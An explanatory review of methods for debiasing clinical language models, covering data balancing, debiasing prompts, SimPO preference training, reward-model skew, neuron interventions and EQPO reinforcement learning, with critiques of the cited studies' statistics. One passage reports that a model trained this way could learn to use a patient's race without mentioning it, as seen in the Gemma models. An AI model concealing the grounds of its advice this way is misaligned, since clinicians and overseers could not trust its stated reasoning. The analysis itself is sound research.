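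Some of the apparent failures reflect disagreement about which words are stigmatising. GPT-4o mini commonly substituted the listed word "reports", which Huang and colleagues treat as a neutral alternative to "insists". Their neutral notes also use "declined" and "believes", which are both on the list that Zhou and colleagues used. That list also includes "control", which made up about a third of all matches in AI-written drafts and must often have been harmless, as in "blood sugar control". A hospital would have to decide which words to remove before it could judge whether a rewriting tool worked.

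Huang and colleagues used the same model for both steps because they considered a separate rewriting model impractical in a hospital. But self-rewriting already runs a model twice for every note, so using a different model for the first step need not add much computation. The hospital would still have to buy, test and maintain a second model.

Zhou and colleagues compared AI-written drafts of notes, based on recorded consultations, with the versions that clinicians signed. Clinicians removed at least one listed stigmatising term from 5.0% of sections but added at least one to 8.2%. The added terms included "apparently", "refused" and "poor historian". A tool that cleaned only the AI's draft would miss these additions, so the hospital would have to rewrite the signed note each time a model used it. It would also have to keep the original so that clinicians could check for lost or altered facts.

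## Fine-tuning on balanced patient cases: the JAMA experiment

Instructions, past cases and rewritten notes don't change a model's weights, so any stereotypes in the weights remain. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, developers give the model prompts paired with the answers it should produce, and software adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely.

One way to fine-tune a model against bias is counterfactual data balancing. Developers copy each patient case several times, change only the patient's sex or ethnicity, and keep the same correct answer for every copy.

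Suppose a model has learned to link the word "Black" with sarcoidosis. When a case describes a Black patient with lung cancer, the model gives the right answer too low a probability, so training makes a large correction. The correction is smaller for the White copy of the same case. If the patient has sarcoidosis, the White copy gets the larger correction. Across the training set, "Black" appears equally often with every diagnosis, so the word doesn't help the model predict the answer, but the symptoms and test results do.

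*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the principle with an image model that learned to name shapes. When the training images included no green examples of one shape, colour strongly affected the model's answers for that shape (0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). The effect fell to 0.49 with 2,000 green examples, 0.25 with 5,000, and 0.02 with the full set. But this model learned from scratch, whereas fine-tuning has to weaken an association that a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, using far fewer examples.

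Balancing also teaches the model that the patient's characteristic never matters, so developers should not copy cases that involve a warranted difference.

### How the researchers varied the cases

*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2025) tested this method on the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals. Each case has a description of about 250 words, a question such as "What is your diagnosis?", four options and a discussion of the right answer. The researchers collected 1,734 cases published between 2013 and 2024.

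The researchers excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health, which would make no sense with a male patient, and cases that already stated the patient's ethnicity. These exclusions were sensible, but they probably removed many of the cases in which sex or ancestry is a real clue. The experiment therefore can't show whether balancing makes a model worse at handling warranted differences.

The researchers then wrote male, female and gender-neutral versions of each case and labelled the patient Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Including the original, each case had about 16 versions. They used cases published up to 2020 for training and 96 cases published after 2022 for the final test. No clinicians took part in the study.

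The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

- **The answer model** trained on 1,409 examples. It read a case with its four options and learned to give the letter of the correct one.
- **The explanation model** trained on 4,044 examples. It also received the correct answer and learned to write only the explanation.

The training cases came from a pool of 858 originals. If the researchers used all of them, the answer model was trained on fewer than two versions of each case on average. The groups were balanced across the whole set, but the set would rarely have included the same case with several labels.

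### What changed after fine-tuning

The results for the answer model are percentage-point differences in accuracy. Results for men and women are relative to gender-neutral cases, and those for ethnic groups are relative to cases that state no ethnicity.

| Patients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.49 | −2.49 |
| Men | +0.93 | −3.49 |
| Arab | −0.98 | +5.48 |
| Asian | −3.47 | +2.51 |
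| Black | +2.48 | −2.44 |
| Hispanic | −1.49 | +2.51 |
| White | −3.47 | +1.52 |

The gap between women and men fell from 1.56 points to 1.00. The gap between the best and worst ethnic groups rose from 5.95 points to 7.92. Accuracy for Black patients went from the highest of any ethnic group to the lowest.

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced gender bias but had mixed effects on ethnic bias. The gender result depends on leaving out the gender-neutral cases. When those cases are included, the widest gap grew from 2.49 points to 3.49, because the model became less accurate for both men and women than for patients of unstated gender. The researchers included neutral cases when they calculated the same kind of gap for their prompting experiments.

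The study does not report the answer model's overall accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so the rise for Arab patients could mean more correct answers about them or fewer about patients with no stated ethnicity. It also does not report a flip rate, although the matched copies would have made one easy to calculate.

### Could chance explain the differences?

The test set contained 1,520 versions of the 96 cases, or roughly 500 for each gender. If the model answered all of them, a gap of 1.56 points is about eight answers and a gap of 1.00 is about five, so the reported reduction in gender bias is a difference of about three answers.

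To judge whether a gap of eight could be luck, a tester would look only at pairs in which the model was right for one gender and wrong for the other. If 50 of the 500 pairs were like this, they would split 29 to 21 in favour of women. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so there may have been no gender gap to correct.

The ethnic gap is harder to dismiss, but it could still come from a few cases. Each ethnic group had about 285 test versions, so 7.92 points is about 23 answers. These versions are three copies of the same 95 or so cases, one for each gender. If the model got eight cases right for Arab patients and wrong for Black patients in all three copies, that would produce the whole gap. Six such cases would have produced the 5.95-point gap before fine-tuning, so the increase could come from two cases. The gap between Arab and Black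 patients is also the largest among ten possible pairs of ethnic groups, so a test of it would need a correction for multiple comparisons. Benkirane and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for any of these gaps.

### Equality of odds and SkewSize

The study reports two other measures of bias. Equality of odds normally requires a model to miss diagnoses at the same rate in every group, and to make false diagnoses at the same rate in every group. A model that catches 80% of heart attacks in both men and women would still fail if it wrongly diagnosed heart attacks in 10% of healthy men and 30% of healthy women.

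Benkirane and colleagues use the name for a simpler measure, the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy. They report that it went from 0.02 before fine-tuning to 0.01 after for gender, and from 0.06 to 0.08 for ethnicity. These are the gaps calculated above, rounded, so they are not separate evidence.

Albuquerque and colleagues introduced SkewSize, a metric that accounts for which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model assesses 100 men and 100 women who are having heart attacks and recognises 80 in each group. It diagnoses the other 20 men with indigestion and the other 20 women with anxiety. Accuracy is equal, but the type of mistake depends entirely on the patient's sex.

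The first step is to calculate an effect size called Cramér's V for each correct answer, in this case heart attack. It runs from 0, when the patient's group makes no difference to the model's answers, to 1, when the two are perfectly linked. For two groups,

*V = √(χ² / N)*

where *N* is the number of patients and *χ²* measures how far the counts are from those expected if sex made no difference. In the example, each wrong diagnosis should have gone to 10 men and 10 women. All four counts are off by 10, and each adds 10²/10 = 10 to *χ²*. The result is *V* = √(40/200), or about 0.45.

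SkewSize is the skewness of the values of *V* for all the correct answers. It is positive when most values are low and a few are high, and negative when most are high and a few are low. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore treat a higher SkewSize as better, while Benkirane and colleagues treat 0 as ideal. Fine-tuning moved the SkewSize for gender from −0.25 to −0.02, an improvement by either standard. For ethnicity, it moved from −0.49 to 0.60, which is better by the first standard but slightly worse by the second.

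Skewness also doesn't measure how large the bias is. Effect sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 have the same skewness as 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, although the bias is ten times larger in the second set. The individual values of *V* would be more useful if the categories were meaningful. In the JAMA cases, the only answers that recur from case to case are the letters A to D, and the researchers shuffled the options. If they used the letters as categories, their SkewSize summarises four numbers with no medical meaning.

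### Debiasing prompts in the same study

Benkirane and colleagues also tested prompts on eight models from 2023 and 2024, using 2,200 versions of 140 cases. One prompt only asked the question. A second added an instruction to avoid bias and gender stereotyping, adapted from earlier work on moral self-correction. A third combined this instruction with chain-of-thought and asked the model to consider, for example, how its decision might change if the patient had a different background.

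The table below gives the widest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between male, female and gender-neutral cases.

| Model | Question only | Debiasing instruction | Instruction and chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.11 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.13 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
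| Gemini Flash | 2.29 | 2.95 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 2.43 |
| Llama 3 | 2.33 | 1.26 | 2.52 |

The instruction narrowed the gap in four models and widened it in four. Adding chain-of-thought narrowed it in three and widened it in five. This is about what would happen if the prompts had no effect on gender bias and the gaps varied at random.

The prompts often had a larger effect on accuracy. The instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3 to 4 points for men, women and neutral cases, and by 4.3 points for Arab patients. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3 points, while chain-of-thought raised it by about 3.

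### When the answers match but the explanations differ

Benkirane and colleagues also looked for bias in the models' explanations by measuring how masculine or feminine the text was. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. From 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, they found the direction in these numbers that best separates feminine from masculine text. An explanation scores above zero if it leans feminine and below zero if it leans masculine.

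With the debiasing instruction, GPT-3.5's accuracy for Arab patients did not change, but its explanations for them moved 0.51 towards the feminine end of the scale. Its explanations for patients with no stated ethnicity hardly moved. In the fine-tuning experiment, the typical score of explanations about women fell from 3.02 to 0.13. The researchers see this as a large reduction in bias, with some overcorrection, and argue that correct answers can rest on biased reasoning.

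The score is poor evidence for either claim, because it changes with ordinary gendered words. By the researchers' own figures, "she is sick" scores 0.22 and "he is sick" scores −0.14, although neither sentence contains a stereotype. An explanation that calls a woman "she" should therefore score as feminine. The score might have fallen from 3.02 to 0.13 only because the fine-tuned model wrote "the patient" more often.

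Stereotypes can remain even when a bias score is near zero. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that word embeddings can still cluster by stereotype after researchers remove the gender direction (cited in Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*).

The other evidence about reasoning contains an apparent error. The researchers estimated which words in a prompt best predicted whether a model would answer correctly. They report that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the influence of "black" weakened from −0.71 to −0.36 when they added chain-of-thought, but in their table −0.36 is the value for "demonstrate". Clinicians could have read the explanations and judged whether the medical reasoning differed between patients.

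### Bias that moves from one characteristic to another

Benkirane and colleagues warn that reducing gender bias can introduce ethnic bias. Their results only weakly support this because the differences are so small. They also balanced their training set by both gender and ethnicity, so they had not neglected ethnicity.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) provide better evidence in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three small models on questions about gender alone, using preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The questions came from BBQ, a large collection of non-medical questions that test for stereotypes. Half of them don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown".

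Across all questions, every model improved on every characteristic. But when the text gave too little information to answer, all three models got significantly worse at questions about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also got worse at those about disability and sexual orientation. The training may have made the models more likely to name a person, which can be correct only when the text contains the answer. Consistent with this, the largest gains were on questions where it does.

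Chand and colleagues tested four other debiasing methods, none of them supervised fine-tuning, on ten small models in 160 experiments. Scores for the target characteristic improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, while 31.5% of the scores for other characteristics got significantly worse. The scores combined bias with the ability to tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one, so some of the harm was general damage to the model. Both studies still give developers a reason to test characteristics they did not try to correct. For example, developers who correct racial bias in a clinical model should test it again for bias related to sex, age and housing.

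### Does fine-tuning work better than prompting?

*Enhancing Fairness in Large Language Models for Clinical Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), a protocol in the methods journal *JoVE*, reports that debiasing prompts reduced bias and fine-tuning reduced it further. The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and Dolly, each with about 7 billion parameters. They wrote six basic prompts and a debiasing version of each, then fine-tuned the models on 25,020 questions with unbiased answers.

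Despite the title, the test contained no patient cases. The models filled in a blank in a sentence by choosing a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word or a neutral one. The bias score was the share of valid answers that used the stereotyped word:

*bias score = stereotyped / (stereotyped + anti-stereotyped + neutral)*

This score can show whether a model has become less likely to complete a sentence with a stereotype, but not whether its medical advice is fair or correct. A model that always chose the anti-stereotyped word would get a perfect score of 0, although its answers would be just as one-sided. Scores also depend on the number of options, because random guessing scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 when a neutral word is added. The fine-tuning data covered the same four characteristics as the test (gender, race, religion and profession), which probably favoured fine-tuning.

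The age of the models may also have favoured fine-tuning over prompting. All three model families date from 2023, and early models of this size followed instructions less reliably, so a prompt was less likely to work. Newer models may respond better to prompts and gain less from fine-tuning. In the BBQ experiment, the average gain was 14.5% for Mistral, the oldest model, 7.6% for Llama 3.1, and 3.7% for Qwen 2.5, the newest. Part of Mistral's gain came from learning to answer in the required format.

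A more relevant comparison comes from children's emergency care. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) prompted every model to ignore details such as race, insurance and housing, then added one such detail to each case and checked whether the urgency level changed. With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5 7B changed 16.0% of its answers. After fine-tuning on about 117,000 triage cases, it changed 5.3%. Both versions gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference.

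The fine-tuned model still responded to added clinical information. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it raised the urgency in every case, up from 86% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced differences between groups. The original model raised the urgency in 17.1% of cases when the family needed an interpreter and in 4.8% when they spoke English. After fine-tuning, both figures were 1.7%.

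Aljohani and colleagues trained the model on ordinary triage cases rather than balanced copies, and it may have become steadier because it had learned to rely on the clinical details. This makes the JAMA experiment harder to interpret. Benkirane and colleagues did not fine-tune a second model on the same number of unaltered cases, so any change could be due to the extra training rather than the balancing.

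Ordinary fine-tuning made one problem worse. When the case mentioned a busy night or weekend, the fine-tuned triage model lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, up from 7.1% before. The model was also trained on urgency levels assigned by nurses, so it could have learned any bias in their ratings.

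## Training a model to prefer answers that ignore demographics

Supervised fine-tuning requires a correct answer for every training case. That suits multiple-choice questions but not open-ended advice, where many answers can be good. Preference optimisation requires only two answers to each case and a judgment about which is better. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

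In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) used this method to train models to give the same medical advice whatever the patient's race or gender. They tested it on four small open-weight models that are now several generations old, so the results don't show how well it works on current models.

### How the researchers made the pairs

A second language model, called the teacher, provided a reference answer for comparison, so no human had to judge the answers. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemini.

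1. The teacher answered a medical question that did not mention the patient's demographics.
2. A program picked demographic details at random from a list, and the teacher added them to the question.
3. The target model, which the researchers wanted to correct, answered the new question twice.
4. Software compared embeddings of the answers to measure how close in meaning each of the target's answers was to the teacher's.
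5. The more similar answer became the preferred one, and the other became the rejected one.

Suppose the question is about pain after an operation, and the teacher recommends paracetamol and a short course of an opioid. The new version of the question describes the patient as a Black woman. One of the target model's answers recommends the same treatment, while the other recommends only paracetamol and warns about addiction. The first answer is closer to the teacher's, so training makes the target model more likely to give it.

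The researchers used about 1,500 questions from EquityMedQA. They wanted the target model to answer questions about any patient the way the teacher model does when it isn't given the patient's background. Christian and Mazor's blinded answers served the same purpose without training, but their method requires running the model twice for every case.

### From a preference to a change in the weights

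For training, Poulain and colleagues used SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). A language model gives each token a probability as it writes. SimPO averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer. The average is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

Using the average log-probability per token keeps length from determining which answer counts as more likely. A 100-token answer with an average of −0.7 has a total of −70, while a 50-token answer with an average of −0.9 has a total of −45. The shorter answer looks more likely by the total only because it is shorter.

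Training works by reducing a number called the loss. If *p* is the average for the preferred answer and *q* the average for the rejected one, the SimPO loss for the pair is

*loss = −log σ(βp − βq − γ)*

Here *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)*, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* sets how strongly the difference between the answers counts, and *γ* is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. Meng and colleagues found that values of 2 to 2.5 for *β* and 0.5 to 1.5 for *γ* usually worked well.

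Suppose *β* is 2, *γ* is 0.5, and the model starts with an average of −0.9 for the preferred answer and −0.7 for the rejected one. The value inside the brackets is 2 × (−0.9) − 2 × (−0.7) − 0.5 = −0.9. Since *σ(−0.9)* is about 0.29, the loss is about 1.24. The table compares this with two possible results of training.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Value in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
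| Before training | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 1.24 |
| After training, good result | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| After training, poor result | −1.2 | −2.0 | 1.1 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the loss is lowest even though the preferred answer is less likely than it was before training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. SimPO also has no term that keeps the model close to its original version. Meng and colleagues found that small training steps and varied data usually kept a model from losing earlier knowledge. Poulain and colleagues used 1,500 questions that were all medical and designed to provoke bias, so they had good reason to check the models' medical knowledge afterwards.

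To save computing power, they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix *W* fixed and trains two much smaller ones, *A* and *B*, so that the model uses *W + AB*. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many.

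### Results on pain, referrals and triage

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which are general models, and Meditron 7B and OpenBioLLM 8B, which had extra medical training. Poulain and colleagues varied race and gender in three sets of vignettes, all chosen so that neither should affect the answer:

- **Pain:** whether to give a painkiller, using cases from Q-Pain.
- **Referral and imaging:** whether the patient needed a specialist or an advanced scan.
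- **Triage:** how strongly the model agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "This patient is exaggerating their level of pain".

For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to each answer, which avoids the noise of sampling answers. They then took the largest gap in these probabilities between any two demographic groups.

| Task | Before training | After training |
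|---|---|---|
| Pain | Meditron was the most sensitive to demographics, with significant differences for some kinds of non-cancer pain | Smaller gaps in all four models, and none significant in Meditron |
| Referral and imaging | OpenBioLLM's gap was over 15 percentage points in 6 of 10 imaging questions, and reached 35 | Smaller gaps in all four models, especially OpenBioLLM and Gemma 2 |
| Triage | OpenBioLLM's ratings differed significantly between most pairs of groups | Some differences remained, but they were not significant |

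The imaging result is less certain than its 35-point gap suggests. Across all ten questions, no two groups differed significantly even before training, so the gaps did not consistently favour one group.

Chain-of-thought prompting generally gave smaller gaps on the pain cases than the other prompts, and combining it with the training worked best.

The researchers then repeated the training with each model as its own teacher. Bias fell almost as much as with Gemini. This suggests the benefit came mostly from leaving demographics out of the reference question, and that the teacher didn't need to be a fairer model. But, as in the JAMA experiment, some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. Training a comparison model on the same pairs, with the preferred answer picked at random, would have shown how much.

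To check whether the models had lost knowledge, the researchers tested them on 500 questions from PubMedQA, which is based on the abstracts of biomedical papers. Accuracy did not fall much, but with 500 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a small loss could go unnoticed. Answering questions about abstracts is also quite different from deciding who needs a scan.

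The gaps may instead have shrunk because training made the models more decisive. Suppose a patient's race raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5. If the model would otherwise say yes 50% of the time, this raises the figure to 62%, a gap of 12 points. If it would otherwise say yes 99% of the time, the figure rises only to 99.4%. The gap almost disappears, although race shifts the log-odds just as much. Patients would then get nearly equal treatment, but some might get opioids or scans they don't need. The researchers' main measure for pain and referrals was the gap, which would shrink whether the model became more decisive or race came to influence it less.

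### Does medical training add bias?

Poulain and colleagues found the most bias in the medically trained models on almost every task. This is surprising, because one might expect medical training to make a model rely more on symptoms and test results. Meditron was an exception on referrals and imaging, where its largest gap was under 2 percentage points. It was also built on Llama 2, which is older than the two general models, so its results on pain may reflect the older base model more than the medical training.

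The same researchers had compared eight models a few months earlier, in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024). Palmyra-Med, a medical model, was more likely to recommend painkillers to Hispanic women with chronic cancer pain than to four other groups. A larger version of Meditron was less likely to recommend them to Hispanic women for three other kinds of pain. These differences appeared in comparisons of two groups at a time, but a test of all the groups together was not significant. The researchers concluded only that medical models were not necessarily better than general ones.

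Newer evidence is also mixed. In the children's triage audit described earlier, Aljohani and colleagues tested several medical models. The table shows how often adding the patient's race, ethnicity or language to the case changed the urgency level.

| Model | Extra medical training | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on triage cases | Yes | 4.6% |
| MedLLaMA2 7B | Yes | 10.5% |
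| MedGemma 4B | Yes | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 19.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 40.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 52.8% |
| MedGemma 27B, text-only version | Yes | 71.7% |

Both 27B versions of MedGemma gave identical answers when the researchers repeated a prompt, so noise does not explain the models' high figures. But the audit can't show whether medical training caused the problem, because it did not include the general models MedGemma was built from.

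In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) took the social histories of 958 patients at a French hospital and removed signs of gender, for example by replacing the French word for a female nurse with both the male and female forms. Nine models then guessed each patient's gender from details such as occupation, marital status and smoking, on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". The researchers measured how far the guesses were from 4.

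The three medical models were biased in the same direction as general models from the same families, but slightly more strongly. Two of them, Med42 and OpenBioLLM, started from Llama 3 70B. In a sample of 100 patients, Med42 linked male patients to certain occupations more strongly than the general model Llama 3.3 did, while OpenBioLLM did so less strongly than Llama 3.3. Ngo and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the medical data used for the extra training.

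That is plausible, although Llama 3.3 is a later version than the one the medical models started from. Guessing someone's gender is not a medical decision, so a model could make stereotyped guesses when asked and still recommend the same treatment for men and women.

### Closeness to a teacher is not fairness

Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answer is not necessarily the fairer one. The method marks one answer as better even when both are biased, and when both are fair, the preferred answer may just be worded more like the teacher's. The method never compares answers about patients from different groups, so it does not directly measure whether those patients are treated alike.

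The similarity score can also miss important differences between answers. "Offer morphine if the pain gets worse" and "do not offer morphine if the pain gets worse" differ by two words, and an embedding model may score them as similar. An answer that mentions the patient's race probably scores a little lower, because the teacher's answer doesn't mention it. Training could therefore teach a model to use race without mentioning it, a behavior Ahsan and Wallace found in the Gemma models.

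The teacher model may also be biased. If its reference answers contain a medical myth, the target model may learn to repeat the myth to every patient, and a counterfactual test would miss the error.

Leaving out a patient's gender doesn't guarantee a gender-neutral answer. In Ngo and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B consistently guessed "male" with high confidence, even though the researchers had removed the signs of gender. This was one of the models that Poulain and colleagues used as its own teacher. If it also defaults to a male patient when a medical question leaves out gender, the training would push its advice for women towards its advice for men. That would be harmful for conditions such as heart attacks if women's symptoms differ from those the model associates with the condition.

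Many developers instead choose the preferred answer with a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that demographic skews in those preferences pass through the reward model into the language model. They propose training the reward model under fairness constraints.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured demographic skew in a reward model called Skywork. They gave it identical answers and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. The model gave the higher score to the version with a white person in 69% of comparisons and to the version with a man in 74%.

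The bonus for white or male prompts was larger for answers that the language model had originally written for a white or male prompt. A fixed bonus would not affect training that compares only answers to the same prompt, but this varying bonus rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to each group. When Demir and colleagues trained a small model with these scores, its answers became more helpful, but it treated different groups less equally. Poulain and colleagues' method avoids this particular problem because it compares every answer with a reference written without demographics.

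### When the answers should differ

Like data balancing, this kind of training can remove warranted differences. Poulain and colleagues recommend checking the training questions for this and, for example, leaving male patients out of questions about pregnancy complications. However, none of their three tests included cases in which race or gender should change the answer, so a model that had learned to ignore sex completely could have done well on all of them.

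Demir and colleagues tested for this problem, though mostly outside medicine. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. Following a policy developed with experts, a language model labeled 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers, and 466 as allowing either. About 1,100 of the pairs came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and 87 of those needed different answers.

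Their most successful method compares answers to two versions of a prompt, such as one about a woman and one about a man. It takes the answers written for the man and changes words such as "he" to "she". The reward model then scores these and the answers written for the woman under the prompt about the woman, and training reduces the difference between the two average scores. This allows harmless differences in wording, which a method that matches the text would penalise.

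The researchers applied this correction only to pairs whose answers should stay the same, and trained on the other prompts in the ordinary way. Three language models used as judges rated the resulting model's answers as more consistent across groups than those of a model with ordinary training. They also rated it as still using demographic information when it was relevant. But on multiple-choice questions about law and occupations where the groups should be treated differently, it got fewer right than the model with ordinary training.

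So even a correction aimed at the right cases can affect the wrong ones. The correction also did not fully solve the original problem, because on a separate test of yes-or-no decisions, the gap between groups grew as much as it did with ordinary training.

### Is the association gone or only hidden?

Preference optimisation rewards a model for its answers, regardless of how it reaches them. A model could therefore learn to give equal advice while keeping the stereotype that used to bias its answers. LoRA makes this more likely because it leaves the original weights unchanged, so the added matrices can only counteract them.

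Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for race and ethnicity signals in the neurons of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Neurons are the individual units whose activity the model combines to produce its output. Some were linked to explicit labels such as "Asian", and others to countries, languages or surnames. One neuron in Qwen was linked to "racism" and "segregation". The signals were spread across many neurons, and the pattern varied between models.

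The researchers then gave each model sentences from hospital notes that only hinted at a patient's background, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. They asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons caused such mistakes by reversing and amplifying the neurons' signals in the cases the models had got wrong. For each model's main type of error, doing this to neurons linked to explicit racial labels corrected all of Qwen's errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. The figures for Qwen and Mistral come from only 27 and 16 errors. A stronger intervention damaged Qwen so much that 63% of its responses contained no recognisable answer.

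Changing neurons linked to indirect clues, such as language or country, worked less well and often left the original mistakes in place. Hu and colleagues think other parts of the network may compensate. They conclude that the intervention "did not erase racial knowledge" but changed how the models used it. Ahsan and Wallace also had mixed results when they adjusted internal features to reduce bias.

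Hu and colleagues studied guesses about race, not diagnosis or treatment, and they did not test preference optimisation. Their results still suggest where a model trained by Poulain and colleagues' method might fail. The training added demographic details to the question, and the tests stated the patient's race and gender directly. A model could learn to ignore "Hispanic woman" but still change its answer when a note says she needs a Spanish interpreter. Testers could check for this by repeating the before-and-after comparison with names, languages and countries of origin, and on medical tasks outside the training.

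Erasing every association with race might not be desirable, because a model that no longer linked sarcoidosis to the groups more likely to have it could miss the disease.

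## Rewarding equal accuracy across patient groups

Poulain and colleagues trained models to give the same advice whatever the patient's race or gender. A model can do that and still miss more disease in one group than in another. Some developers therefore aim for the other standard of fairness, equal accuracy. They try to make the model more accurate for the patients it serves badly, without requiring it to treat every patient identically.

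Most of this work concerns vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Swapping a word can't turn a young patient's X-ray into an old patient's, so researchers usually compare accuracy between groups instead of running counterfactual tests.

### Learning from graded attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, software scores the answer with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. In GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times, and the software compares those answers with one another. The "group" in the name is this set of answers, not a group of patients.

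If answer *i* receives reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model diagnoses the same skin photograph ten times and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one:

| Correct answers out of 10 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
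|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| 5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

When the model fails every attempt at a case, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from that case. This is more likely with patients from a group the model serves badly. If only one of ten attempts succeeds, that answer gets a very large advantage, even if it was a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this side effect to the division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

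GRPO also does not adjust for patient group. If 90% of the training cases come from one group, that group has roughly 90% of the influence on the weight updates.

### How EQPO changes the weighting

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, adjust GRPO so that small or badly served groups count for more. They divide each advantage by a "temperature" for the patient's group:

*T = √N × average reward*

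Here *N* is the number of cases from that group. A second temperature of the same form applies to the whole dataset, so small datasets also gain weight. The software then rescales all the advantages together to keep the size of the update steady.

In the example below, both groups come from one dataset, and the advantages are about the same size in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 100 |
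| Average reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Temperature | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Cases divided by temperature | 25 | 25 |
| Share of the update with GRPO | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the update with EQPO | 50% | 50% |

If the model were equally accurate for both groups, group B's share would be 33%, because the square root offsets only part of the difference in size. When one group has 100 times as many patients as the other, EQPO raises the smaller group's share from about 1% to 9%.

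Dividing by *N* instead of its square root would offset the whole difference. When Dai and colleagues tried this on one model, the accuracy gap shrank from 9.3 to 8.0 percentage points, but the F1 score fell from 0.30 to 0.27, and they report unstable training.

Dai and colleagues criticise GRPO because the model learns nothing from cases it always gets wrong, but EQPO doesn't solve this problem. It only rescales GRPO's advantages, and the advantages for those cases are zero, so rescaling doesn't change them.

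### What EQPO achieved

The researchers trained three vision-language models on seven public collections with about 280,000 items in total, including chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, skin images and lung ultrasound. They compared EQPO with GRPO alone, two similar reinforcement learning methods, and GRPO combined with two older fairness remedies. One remedy rebalances the training cases, and the other concentrates on the group with the worst results. The groups were four age brackets and two sexes, so the results don't cover race.

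| Model and training | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy gap | F1 gap | Gap in disease detected | Gap in wrong positive diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3 8B, GRPO | 76.6% | 0.301 | 10.1 | 0.092 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| QoQ-Med3 8B, EQPO | 78.7% | 0.302 | 9.3 | 0.053 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma 4B, GRPO | 80.0% | 0.312 | 8.6 | 0.080 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
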